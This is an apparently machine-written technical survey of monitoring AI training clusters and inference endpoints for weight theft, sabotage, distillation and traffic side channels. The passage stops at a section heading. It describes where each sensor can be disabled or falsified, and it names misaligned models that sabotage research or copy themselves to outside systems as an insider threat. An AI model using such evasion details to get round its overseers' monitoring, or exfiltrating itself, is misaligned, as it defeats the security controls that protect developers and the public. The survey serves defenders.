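# Monitoring AI Training Traffic and Inference Endpoints for Security Anomalies

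## The systems to be watched and the threats to them

Security monitoring of AI systems means recording activity on the machines and networks that train and run AI models, and searching those records for signs of theft, tampering or misuse. AI companies monitor two kinds of system. A training cluster is a large group of specialised chips that spends weeks or months producing a model. An inference service runs the finished model for the people and programs that send it prompts. Both hold the model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's involvement.

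Much of the work is ordinary computer security. Someone who wants to steal from an AI company will probably start with a stolen password or an unpatched server, as they would at a bank. The assets are less ordinary, and existing security standards do not fully cover them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that these standards do not define weights, saved copies of a training run or the runs themselves as critical data. Security staff also lack a common vocabulary for events such as the theft of weights or the sabotage of a run.

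### A training step, from storage to checkpoint

Training teaches a language model to predict text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. Storage servers send batches of these numbers to the accelerators, the GPUs or similar chips that do the computation. The batches travel over the front-end network, the ordinary network that links the cluster to storage, administrators and the outside. The accelerators run the tokens through the model's layers, compare its predictions with the text that came next, and compute a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error.

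A single chip can't hold a large model or process the training data in a reasonable time, so engineers spread the job over thousands of chips. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, reportedly took more than 10,000 GPUs (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *The Life of a Token*). These chips, called accelerators, combine their results through collective operations, which are coordinated exchanges in which many accelerators pool or share data. The exchanges run over the back-end network, a fast network that links the accelerators during a job. Machines on this network commonly use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without going through the operating system.

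What crosses the back-end network depends on how engineers divide the work. If each group of accelerators holds a full copy of the model and sees different text, the groups exchange gradients. If each group holds only some of the layers, it passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the group with the next layers. Engineers can also split a single layer over several chips, which then trade partial results within that layer. Avesani and colleagues give simple formulas for the sizes involved:

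S_grad = P × s

S_act = B × T × d × s

P is the number of weights and s the number of bytes per value. B is the number of text sequences in a batch, T the number of tokens in each sequence, and d the number of values the model uses to represent each token. A model with 100 billion weights and two-byte values has 200 gigabytes of gradients to share at every step. Eight sequences of 4,096 tokens, with 10,000 two-byte values per token, make about 0.66 gigabytes of activations. Actual network traffic will differ from these figures because it also depends on the collective algorithm and the network layout. But engineers make the choices that determine the payloads before the run starts, so a defender knows roughly what to expect.

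Once the accelerators have combined their gradients, they adjust the weights and the next batch begins. The cluster also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run from which training can resume after a failure. A checkpoint holds the weights and usually the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts them. The cluster sends it to storage through the front-end network. A long run can leave many checkpoints, each with a complete copy of the weights at that point, on servers that administrators and other software can reach. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, one of which is through additional, less secure copies.

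Some companies train one model across several data centres, which requires long-distance links between them. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn that attackers could intercept traffic on these links because such training relies on public network infrastructure. Their paper, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, is a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### A request, from gateway to log

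An inference endpoint is the network address where users or programs send prompts to a model and receive responses. A request first reaches the gateway, which authenticates the sender, usually by a secret key that belongs to an account. The gateway then checks that the account is within its limits and forwards the prompt. Every prompt and response passes through the gateway, which Guo and Tomlinson call "a critical security chokepoint".

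The inference server sits behind the gateway, holds the model's weights and computes the response. It processes the prompt, calculates a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats, so the response leaves the server one token at a time. The service also writes a log, which typically records the account, the time and the lengths of the prompt and response, along with the text itself where privacy rules and the company's retention policy allow.

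This arrangement puts the company's most valuable file on a machine that takes requests from the public. RAND treats the need for constant online availability as a hard constraint on how far a company can isolate a commercial model. It also lists more places where weights need protection than the two just described: in training, in the research environment where staff modify trained models, in internal use, behind the public endpoint, and on the premises of any outside organisation that runs its own copy of the model. In that last case, the developer may have no sensors.

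### What attackers want and where they would leave traces

Weights are the most obvious target because a thief needs so little else. According to RAND, the thief also needs the model's architecture, which might be inferred from the weights, and computing power to run it, which in 2024 cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The thief can also strip out the safety training. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, distinguishes three routes by which the file could leave the building: the main network, the separate network that administrators use to manage machines, and covert channels. Frontier weights run to terabytes, which helps the defender because such a large outgoing transfer is easier to notice. Stealing a checkpoint produces the same outgoing volume, preceded by an unusual read on a storage server.

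Transfer size is much less useful for detecting theft of text, because someone who copies selected training data from storage may move very little. Users' prompts pass through the gateway and the inference server's memory and may then be stored in logs, so the signs to look for are reads of those logs and unusual processes on the gateway or inference server.

Other intruders want to use the accelerators. They may run their own jobs on a hijacked machine, which shows up as computation that no scheduler assigned. Or they may steal a customer's key and send requests at the customer's expense, which shows up in the request log and on the bill.

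A saboteur alters training data, code or weights, without taking anything out, so that the model performs badly or misbehaves on a hidden trigger. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group on AI security, argued in a 2025 talk, *Security*, that sabotage becomes more attractive as rival countries draw level, and that a covert attack with a gradual effect could set a developer back substantially. Sabotage would leave traces in changed files, unexpected writes to storage and the behaviour of the run itself. Faulty hardware can also corrupt results without raising an error, which makes sabotage one of the harder threats to recognise.

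Attackers can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, in which they collect its ordinary responses and train another model on them. This involves no unauthorised file transfer, and the inference server behaves normally. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), which summarises the NIST draft, attackers usually do this with large-scale automation, so the evidence is in the pattern of requests.

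This kind of monitoring mostly misses the theft of valuable techniques and design know-how, the subject of *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). From 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. An employee can pass one on in a short conversation, which no traffic sensor will detect. Experts consulted for the study ranked human intelligence operations as the highest-priority threat.

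### Who the attackers are

Unlike outside criminals, insiders don't have to break in, so there is no break-in for defenders to detect. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) separates "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights, from "sophisticated" ones, who have standing access or can request it for a limited time. A basic insider must still exceed their permissions, but a sophisticated one may only need to misuse them, so records of a theft can look much like records of normal work.

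State services have money, patience and methods unknown to the public. RAND cautions that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years, and that known cases therefore understate what such services can do.

Paying customers who break the terms of use are hard to group with the other attackers because they hold valid keys and send well-formed requests. Only the purpose or pattern of those requests is wrong. RAND's analysis covers distillation but otherwise excludes the misuse of legitimate access.

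The newest threat is the model itself. A model that acts through tools can run commands, read files and open network connections, often with permissions its developer gave it for useful work. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) class misaligned or compromised models that sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect defences against state attackers to address much of this threat too, but their first draft contains no measures specific to misaligned models.

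### The scale of security levels

A company cannot stop every attacker, so it has to state which ones it means to stop. The common scale for this comes from RAND's 2024 report, which defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest kind of operation that a system at each level should withstand. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced the definitions unchanged in 2026.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Largest operation in that class |
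|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers on opportunistic attacks | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or one employee with sensitive access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

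RAND recommends more monitoring at each security level (SL) up to SL4. SL1 requires an access log. SL2 adds a record of all sensitive interactions and monitoring of copies of the weights across the company's network. SL3 adds automated anomaly detection and manual review of sensitive interactions. SL4 adds hardware protection for the logs so that an intruder cannot rewrite them. RAND lists no further monitoring measure for SL5 and relies instead on completely isolated networks.

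These assignments rest on interviews with about thirty experts rather than on tests of defended systems. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

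Companies have mostly stated lower aims. In May 2025 Anthropic aimed to stop criminal groups, corporate spies, basic insiders and untargeted state attacks, but placed sophisticated insiders and targeted state operations out of scope. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework named SL2 for models that could substantially help to cause mass casualties, which Nevo criticized in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Thiergart guessed, also in May 2025, that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, but called the estimate informal, and it is now a year and a half old.

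The 2026 standard by Thiergart and colleagues sets engineering requirements for the top level, SL5, which had previously been a goal. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group with members from AI laboratories, government and data-centre operators. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 appeared in March and concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a widely used American catalogue of security controls, so organisations that already follow the catalogue can see what is new.

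The standard centers on a network with no outside connection. Inside it, "Weight Enclaves" isolate the machines that handle the most sensitive weights, and hardware caps how fast data can leave them. RAND's report dealt only with the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, but the standard also covers the integrity and availability of models, along with research software, inputs and outputs. The isolated network supports training and a company's internal use of its models, and contains nothing that the public can reach, so a company that sells access over the internet must still defend its endpoint by other means.

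Work on the lower levels is also continuing. The agenda for a July NIST workshop (NIST, 2026) lists the SL5 overlay alongside a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Baselines, false positives and observable signals

Whoever the attacker is, a defender needs some baseline, a description of the system's normal activity to compare new activity against. For a training cluster, this might include the timing of gradient exchanges and the hours when checkpoints go to storage. An endpoint's baseline might include the usual number of requests per account. If an intruder was already inside when the defender recorded the baseline, it will wrongly include the intruder's activity as normal.

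A false positive is a harmless event that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. For example, a scheduled checkpoint save and the first stage of a theft may both move a full copy of the weights over the front-end network, and a detector that looks only at volume will flag both. The destination, account and time may distinguish them. The table pairs each threat with the signals it could affect.

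| Threat | Where traces would appear | Observable signals |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights or checkpoints | Storage, front-end and management networks, outer boundary | Unusual file reads, outgoing volume, new destinations |
| Weights hidden in responses | Inference server, endpoint | Responses that differ from what the model should produce |
| Theft of training data or prompts | Storage, gateway, request logs | Unusual reads and exports, unfamiliar processes |
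| Hijacked computing power | Accelerators, job scheduler, billing records | Computation without an assigned job, sudden use of a dormant key |
| Sabotage of a training run | Data storage, code, accelerators, back-end network | Changed files, unexpected writes, altered timing or training results |
| Distillation and other misuse by customers | Gateway, request logs | Volume, repetition and coordination across accounts |
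| A model acting outside its task | Tool logs, server processes, networks | Unexpected commands, use of credentials, outgoing connections |

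## Placing the sensors, and where ordinary monitoring falls short

Ordinary companies monitor their computers mainly with a sensor at the edge of the network, which inspects what comes in and goes out, and security software on each machine, which records programs, files and connections. Neither works as well in an AI cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation found that common standards rest on the assumption that the important traffic crosses the edge, whereas a training cluster's heaviest traffic runs between the machines inside it, on networks with no point where it can be inspected or blocked. Much of that traffic also bypasses the operating system, where the security software runs.

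Defenders therefore have to combine sensors. For each one, they need to know what it records, what it misses, how much it slows the workload, and whether an intruder who controls the machine could falsify its records.

### Switches and mirrored ports

A switch forwards traffic between machines, and it can supply two kinds of evidence. A flow record lists the source, destination, start time, duration and size of one transfer. A mirrored port copies the packets themselves to a separate server, which can inspect their contents. Both work outside the monitored machines, so they barely affect a job's speed, and an intruder on one of those machines can't edit what the switch recorded.

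*Cray EX40 Cluster Network Intrusion Detection System* (Wild, 2023) describes a trial of port mirroring on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. For three months, a 10-gigabit port copied the cluster's front-end traffic to a server running the free programs Suricata, which looks for known signs of attack, and Zeek, which turns traffic into detailed logs. Wild chose a mirrored port over a dedicated network tap to save money, and added packet filters to cope with very large transfers.

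Almost everything the programs found was misconfiguration:

- Requests to look up machine names made up about 35% of the captured traffic, and 97% of them were anomalous. A single node caused most of these by asking for non-existent components about 40,000 times an hour.
- Both programs flagged possible password guessing. One source failed to log in 1,610 times in 14 hours. Every case came from a user's badly configured software.
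- The laboratory's web proxy rejected about 37% of outbound web requests, many of them sent by misconfigured components to addresses that work only locally.
- Four security certificates were invalid, but staff had signed them themselves on purpose.

Wild reports no intruder and no planted attacks, so the trial can't show how many intrusions the tools would have caught. The trial does suggest a new sensor will mostly produce repair work at first. That work is worth doing because an intruder is harder to spot among 40,000 pointless requests an hour.

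Packet inspection is much harder on the back-end network. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network card has a 400-gigabit link, according to *SkimROOT* (2025), a study of data filtering for physics experiments. That is forty times the speed of the Los Alamos port. A 1,500-byte packet can arrive every 30 nanoseconds, and a large cluster has thousands of links. Filters make the load manageable, but a filter that skips big transfers also misses the contents of a stolen checkpoint. The defender should therefore still record the size of every flow.

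Flow records scale better, and they reveal a lot. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used them to work out what was running on a shared training platform whose operator can't see its customers' settings. The system first groups accelerators that exchange traffic, since only members of the same job should do so. It then divides the traffic into training steps using the gaps between transfers, and classifies each pair of accelerators by the sizes of its transfers. Pairs that pass activations between layers send flows of one size, while pairs that share gradients send flows of several sizes.

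The system used one minute of records to find 19 jobs among 2,880 accelerators, and the jobs' owners helped verify the result. On five jobs of 1,024 accelerators each, it classified every pair correctly. It also reconstructed the timeline of another job to within 0.3% of the software's own measurements.

Traffic inside a machine never reaches a switch, so Jiang and colleagues had to use the cluster's physical layout to fill the gap. Flow records also contain no content. The system has been used since October 2024 to detect slow networks and faulty equipment, which is a different problem from detecting someone who disguises a theft as normal traffic.

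### Network cards with their own processors

A data processing unit is a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system. It sits between a machine and the network, so with the right setting it can see traffic that the machine's own software misses, including RDMA. *SkimROOT* describes an embedded mode, in which the unit handles everything that enters or leaves the machine, and a separated mode, in which traffic can reach the machine without passing through the unit's processors. A company that leaves the unit in separated mode could therefore have no sensor there.

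The main advantage is independence from the host, the machine the card sits in. *SADRA* (2026), a design for controlling access to remote memory, explains that the card can keep its security state out of the host's reach and accept requests only through defined interfaces. An intruder who controls the host could then send requests but couldn't switch off the checks. This separation depends on how secure those interfaces are, however. BlueField-3 supports remote logins from the host, so an intruder who finds the right password or key there might get into the card too.

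Speed is the other difficulty. *TurboRetry* (2026), which used BlueField-3 to absorb floods of connection requests, reports that it is hard to get both low delay and high throughput when moving network functions onto the card. *FSNIC* (2026) puts a small intrusion detector into a card's programmable circuits to examine flows, but the detector has not yet been tested on a physical card with live traffic. NVIDIA claims that the newer BlueField-4 can enforce network and file policies at up to 800 gigabits per second.

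According to NVIDIA's documentation, the card can also run DOCA Argus, a service that reads parts of the host's memory to look for signs of attack. Argus needs no software on the host, so an intruder there has nothing to uninstall. But it takes information only from the structures that the operating system's kernel keeps, such as its records of running programs, and malicious code inside a permitted program might leave those looking normal. NVIDIA also claims that Argus detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than comparable tools without slowing the system, but that figure doesn't measure the share of intrusions it catches.

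### The host's operating system

Monitoring software on the host gives the most detail about logins, commands, files and ordinary network connections. It is also the easiest sensor for an intruder to defeat, because anyone who controls the operating system can stop the software or alter its reports. Sending each record to another machine as soon as it is written protects the records made before the intruder took control, but not those made afterward.

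Ordinary monitoring's biggest blind spot is the back-end network, where data moves by remote direct memory access (RDMA). A program normally asks the kernel to send each message, and security software can record the request. With RDMA, the program writes a description of the transfer into a queue in memory and then writes to a "doorbell", a register on the network card. The card reads the description and moves the data. The kernel helps set up the connection but takes no part in the individual transfers, so security software that records kernel requests doesn't see them.

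GPU-initiated communication takes the CPU out of the transfer too. The GPU writes the transfer's description in its own memory and rings the network card's doorbell directly. *SigmaTrace* (Baydamirli and Unat, 2026) explains that these steps look like any other memory operation to the host. NVIDIA's standard profiler shows the GPU program as one unbroken block and reports only the network card's total traffic, not broken down by GPU or program.

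Baydamirli and Unat's SigmaTrace can watch these transfers. However the GPU prepares a transfer, it must write to the card's doorbell, so SigmaTrace gives it a page of ordinary memory in place of the real one. A CPU thread watches that page, records each write, starts copying the queued transfer descriptions and passes the signal to the card. The descriptions contain each transfer's size and destination.

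The tool adds more delay when it records more detail. In a worst-case test, with four GPUs sharing one network card, forwarding the doorbell signals added 2–4% to the time of each operation, and reading the descriptions as well raised this to 22–46%. Tracing transfers started by the processor added only 1.3% for a common collective operation on 128 GPUs. More detail also takes more storage. In one benchmark on 32 machines, the fullest setting produced two billion events and 81 gigabytes of data, while totals alone took 3.5 megabytes. A defender could reasonably collect totals all the time and reserve full traces for investigations.

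SigmaTrace also revealed a likely source of false alarms. When Baydamirli and Unat served the language model DeepSeek-V3 on four machines, the busiest sent 2.13 times as much data as the least busy, even though nothing was wrong. A rule requiring identical traffic from every machine would have flagged this difference.

But SigmaTrace was built to find performance problems in programs whose owners cooperate, which is a basic weakness in a security sensor. It loads into the program it observes, so an intruder could start a program without it, and it can't follow library code built directly into a program. Its GPU tracing also works only with NVIDIA GPUs and Mellanox network cards.

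### The communication library

Most training programs leave these transfers to a library, such as NVIDIA's NCCL, which carries out the collective operations. Monitoring inside the library can show what each transfer is for, which can only be inferred from traffic at a switch. NVIDIA's *Enhancing Communication Observability of AI Workloads with NCCL Inspector* presents a plugin that logs every collective operation, and the company describes it as light enough to leave on permanently. A later version can send live measurements to a dashboard, labelled by job, machine, GPU and message size, according to NVIDIA's *Real-Time Performance Monitoring and Faster Debugging with NCCL Inspector and Prometheus*.

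These logs can show that a job has begun to communicate with a different group of machines or to exchange messages of unusual size. They omit any program that doesn't use NCCL. Recording direct transfers between two accelerators requires NCCL 2.30.3 or later, according to the cloud provider Nebius.

An intruder can easily disable the plugin. According to NVIDIA's documentation, it is off by default, and one environment variable turns it on. On Nebius's service, a user can switch it off for a job by adding one parameter to the launch command. An alert should therefore fire whenever a running job produces no logs.

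### Accelerator counters

Accelerators report telemetry, or measurements of their own activity, such as power use, temperature, memory use and the share of time they are busy. Collecting these readings adds little overhead. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine counters once a second without measurably slowing the work. By comparison, they cite overheads of 1,200–5,300% for a method that uses a detailed profiler. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine GPU models, and wrongly labelled 3.06% of other work as training.

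Monitoring a single counter is not enough. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) recorded a GPU running various workloads, including an imitation cryptocurrency miner. While running the miner, the GPU drew 87 watts, twice its idle level, but the counter for processor use stayed at 0%, so an alarm on processor use alone would have missed it. Detecting simulated data theft was harder and took two readings together, power use below the idle level and a raised outgoing data rate.

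*When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) reports that a GPU that becomes inaccessible can disappear from the measurements while the others on the same machine still look normal. Monitoring software should therefore compare the devices that report with a list of expected devices, and treat a missing one as an event.

The readings usually reach the defender through software on the host, which an intruder there may control. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that current GPUs offer little trusted telemetry and that a well-resourced adversary can modify or virtualise the GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy figures depend on their assumption that no one can disable the counters, change their values or feed false ones to the monitor.

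### Storage, model registries and the management network

Storage logs are the most direct evidence that someone has copied a checkpoint, because they can record which account read which file, when, and how much of it. A model registry, the catalogue from which staff and servers fetch finished models, can record the same details for each download. Logging a read adds almost no overhead, however large the file. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system with strong controls on access and changes, though this is design advice, not a test result.

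Storage logs record reads from storage, but not what happens to a file afterward. An inference server already holds the weights in memory, so a thief who copies them from there won't cause a new read. A captured training machine may also be authorized to fetch a checkpoint. If the storage server keeps the log, an intruder on the training machine can't delete the entry, but the entry will look legitimate. Comparing it with the job scheduler's records could show whether the job needed to read that file at that time.

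The network that administrators use to manage machines needs its own sensors. Servers contain small separate computers, called baseboard management controllers, that can restart a machine or change its low-level software even when its operating system is off. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that an intruder who takes over this management layer can spread across a cluster. It wants companies to isolate the management network, protect it as strictly as their most sensitive systems and monitor it where they can. This network carries little traffic compared with the back-end network, so inspecting every packet should be practical.

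### The inference gateway

Prompts and responses are normally encrypted in transit, so a sensor between the user and the service can't read them, but the gateway can because the encryption ends there. It can also connect a request to an account and compare it with the account's earlier requests, which no switch or accelerator counter can do. The gateway already handles every request, so basic logging adds little delay. Keeping the full text takes more storage and creates a new store of private data to protect.

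The gateway records only the traffic that passes through it. If an intruder copies weights from the inference server over another connection, the gateway has no record of it. The gateway also can't verify that a response from the server came from the model. An intruder on the server can falsify what the server sends to the gateway, such as the reported number of tokens produced. But as long as the gateway runs on a separate machine, the intruder can't change its record of what passed through.

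### What outsiders can learn from encrypted responses

Encryption hides the text of a response but leaves its size and timing visible. The usual methods add a roughly fixed amount to each message, as McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, summarise:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

Because the overhead, C, is constant, a chatbot that sends each token as soon as the model produces it reveals the length of every token to anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network.

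*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that reconstructs chatbot responses from the lengths of their tokens. Some services sent the whole response so far in every message, so subtracting the size of one message from the next gave the length of the new token. The researchers trained a language model to turn sequences of these lengths back into English, using each recovered sentence as context for the next. For the opening segments of responses, where chatbots tend to use stock phrases, they reported reconstructing 27% accurately and inferring the topic of 53%. Averaged over whole responses, the rates fell to about 9% and 38%. Most of the companies they contacted fixed the problem within a month.

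McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether an eavesdropper could identify conversations about one sensitive topic without recovering any text. They sent 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with more than 11,000 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted responses. They estimated that if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic, an eavesdropper could find at least a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms for 17 of the models. The estimate extrapolates from a much smaller test, so an eavesdropper might well do worse on real traffic.

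They also tested three defences, using a score that reaches 100% when a classifier finds every target without false alarms:

| Defence | How it works | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Adds random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | Mixes in false messages | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The defences protected the GPT-4o mini versions in the table unusually poorly. For most of the other models tested, batches of five tokens removed most of the risk. Batching makes text appear in bursts, while packet injection keeps it flowing but doubles or triples the traffic. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, after the researchers had collected their main results. Some other companies declined to act or didn't reply. McDonald and Bar Or thought the padding they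 tested probably made the leak too small to be a practical risk, at least against the attacks then known.

Other studies show that encrypted traffic can reveal more than a topic. *NetEcho* (2025) recovered approximations of responses, though it had more trouble with prompts. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, identified with 97.7% accuracy which of ten models had produced a response. They also tested a classifier on the encrypted traffic between teams of AI agents and their model. It identified which of ten kinds of task a team was doing about 85% of the time. It was still right more than half the time without message sizes, so padding alone wouldn't hide what the agents were doing.

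These tests made the eavesdropper's task somewhat easier than it would be with commercial traffic, which is messier. Pouryousef and colleagues ran small open models on their own server, and the classifier only had to choose among possibilities it had already seen.

Eavesdropping raises no alarm because the eavesdropper sends no requests, needs no account and leaves nothing in the gateway's logs. A company therefore has to limit what its traffic reveals in advance, with padding or batching. It also has to protect its own flow records, since anyone who steals them gets much of what an eavesdropper would. Records from a training cluster can also reveal how engineers divided a job.

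### How the task differs from ordinary monitoring

The table compares an office or web network with an AI cluster and its endpoint.

| | Ordinary monitoring | AI training and inference |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic pattern | Many irregular exchanges, often across the network's edge | Large, repeated exchanges inside the cluster; streams of tokens at the endpoint |
| Asset size | Often megabytes or gigabytes | Up to terabytes for frontier weights |
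| Unit of analysis | A packet, program, file or login | A job, training step, collective operation or account history |
| Visibility | The operating system handles most connections | RDMA bypasses the kernel; GPU-initiated transfers also bypass the processor |
| Cost of stopping | Usually one machine or service offline | Possibly thousands of accelerators idle |
| Typical false alarm | A forgotten password or software update | A checkpoint save, restarted job or uneven load |

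Training traffic is regular, which helps defenders, but its pattern depends on where a job runs. Avesani and colleagues point out that an exchange may stay inside one machine or cross several layers of the network, depending on where the accelerators are. If the scheduler moves a job, the switches may record quite different traffic even though the training itself hasn't changed. Monitoring software therefore needs the scheduler's records as well as the network's.

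### A minimal set and a fuller one

A small operator, such as a company that adapts an open model and serves it from a few rented machines, can cover the main routes with five sources:

- gateway logs of accounts, times and token counts
- storage logs of every read of the weights
- flow records at the network's edge, with totals for each destination
- host records of logins and new programs, sent immediately to a separate system
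- basic accelerator counters, with an alert when a device stops reporting

This mostly requires turning on logs and keeping them where an intruder on the inference server can't reach them. If the operator can do only some of this at first, the storage and edge records should come early, because they provide two separate chances to detect model theft. The operator should also check that its serving software pads or batches streamed responses.

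A frontier developer also needs to monitor traffic inside the cluster. It should collect flow records from the back-end switches and inspect packets on the front-end and management networks. It should run data processing units in embedded mode and disable logins to them from the host. It should also turn on the communication library's logs for every job, but use detailed RDMA tracing only for samples and investigations.

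With that many sensors, the developer can check the ones an intruder could falsify against the ones an intruder can't reach. If the library's log accounts for far less traffic between two machines than the switches recorded, another program may be using the network, or someone may have altered the log. An accelerator that reports being idle while its machine's power supply shows a heavy load would also warrant investigation. So far, the case for these comparisons rests on design reasoning, because the studies above mostly tested one sensor at a time, and several were designed to detect faults or slow jobs rather than intruders.

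## Learning normal training traffic and telling attacks from faults

Training traffic is easier to predict than office traffic because a training job follows the configuration that engineers gave it at the start, while office traffic depends on what thousands of people choose to open and download. A training job also repeats the same step thousands of times and may run for weeks or months, which gives a defender plenty of normal traffic to learn from. Meta's LLaMA-3, for example, took about 54 days on 16,000 GPUs (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*).

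The difficulty is that large clusters break constantly, and a broken machine departs from the baseline too.

### What each worker sends

Copies of a model usually combine their gradients through an all-reduce, a collective operation that adds up everyone's values and returns the total to everyone. Avesani and colleagues describe a common version in which N workers form a ring. Each worker cuts its gradient into N chunks. The workers pass chunks around the ring, adding their own values as they go, until each worker holds the finished total for one chunk. They then pass the finished chunks around so that every worker gets all of them. Each half of the process takes N − 1 transfers of one chunk, so a worker with a gradient of size M sends this much per step:

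2 × (N − 1) / N × M

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights and each gradient value takes two bytes, so a full set of gradients takes 140 gigabytes. Engineers split the model over eight accelerators and train 64 copies. At every step, each accelerator combines its 17.5 gigabytes of gradients with those of its 63 counterparts in the other copies. To do this, it sends 2 × 63/64 × 17.5, or about 34 gigabytes. All 512 accelerators together send nearly 18 terabytes per step.

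The configuration also determines which workers exchange data with each other. In a single ring of 64 workers, only 64 of the 2,016 possible pairs exchange gradients. Activations travel only between groups of workers that hold neighbouring layers.

The traffic pattern depends on how engineers divide the work among GPUs. Avesani and colleagues give the example of a model the size of GPT-2 running on eight GPUs. If the GPUs split each layer, they exchange 50 megabytes every 1.5 milliseconds while computing predictions. If each GPU holds a full copy of the model instead, they share 256 megabytes of gradients once per update. Either way, traffic comes in short bursts that can nearly fill a link, separated by quiet periods while the GPUs compute. The communication library can also replace the ring with a tree, which moves the same total amount of data but loads some links more heavily, so a defender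 needs to know which algorithm the job uses.

Suppose a thief copies the 140 gigabytes of weights over an hour. That takes about 0.3 gigabits a second, less than 0.1% of one 400-gigabit link. Four of the workers above send that much data in a single step. An alarm on total volume inside the cluster would miss the theft, and an alarm on peaks would go off during normal training. But 0.3 gigabits a second would stand out at a boundary that should carry little outgoing data.

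Inside the cluster, peers and destinations therefore matter more than volume. A worker that sends even a modest amount of data to a machine outside its assigned groups deserves attention. But this check can miss a thief who controls a single machine. Engineers usually keep the accelerators that split a layer inside one machine, so in this example each of the 64 machines would hold the complete model. The thief wouldn't need to send anything unusual over the back-end network, and the first abnormal transfer could be the one that leaves the cluster.

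### Building the baseline

The defender can start from the job's declared layout. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) presents a tool that reads this layout to find faulty workers. The tool gives each worker coordinates, such as which copy of the model it belongs to, which layers it holds and which slice of each layer. Workers that differ only in the copy they belong to do equivalent work on different text. For example, if eight workers hold four copies of the model, each split in two, workers 0, 2, 4 and 6 each hold the same half and workers 1, 3, 5 and 7 each hold the other. A defender can use the same coordinates to list the pairs that should exchange gradients, and the formula above to predict how much they send. The defender can then check flow records from the switches to see whether the job follows its declared layout.

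A detector can also compare machines doing the same work at the same time. Wang prefers this to comparing a machine with its own past, because normal timing and results vary with the layer, the input and the stage of training. Peers go through these phases together, so the detector doesn't need separate limits for each phase, as a history-based one does. The group needs at least three machines, because if only two differ, the detector can't tell which is wrong. Large jobs usually have enough. The largest version of Llama 3 was trained with groups of 128 equivalent workers, and an older one-trillion-weight model with groups of six.

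Comparing workers with each other can't reveal a change that affects all of them equally, such as altered code that every worker loads. The defender also needs to compare each step with earlier steps of the same kind, using its duration, the bytes sent between each pair of workers and the order of the collective operations. For example, a step that ends with a checkpoint save should be compared with other steps that end with one. Mixture-of-experts models need looser limits because they send each token to a few specialised parts of the model, so the size of some transfers varies with the text.

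Finally, the defender has to rebuild the baseline when the job changes, and some ordinary changes look alarming. When the AI company Poolside restarts a training job, one copy of the model fetches the checkpoint and broadcasts the weights to the other copies over RDMA, to avoid overloading storage (*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, 2026). In the switch traffic, this could look like someone distributing the entire model across the cluster. Poolside also lengthened its training texts in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 32,000 and then 128,000, which can change the size of activation transfers.

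Traffic can also change route without anyone changing the job. *SHIFT* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes software that moves a machine's traffic to another of its network cards when one fails, and moves it back when the card recovers. A rule that identifies machines by their network cards would report an unknown sender after the switch. The baseline should therefore link each card to its machine and each machine to its place in the job.

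### How often large clusters fail

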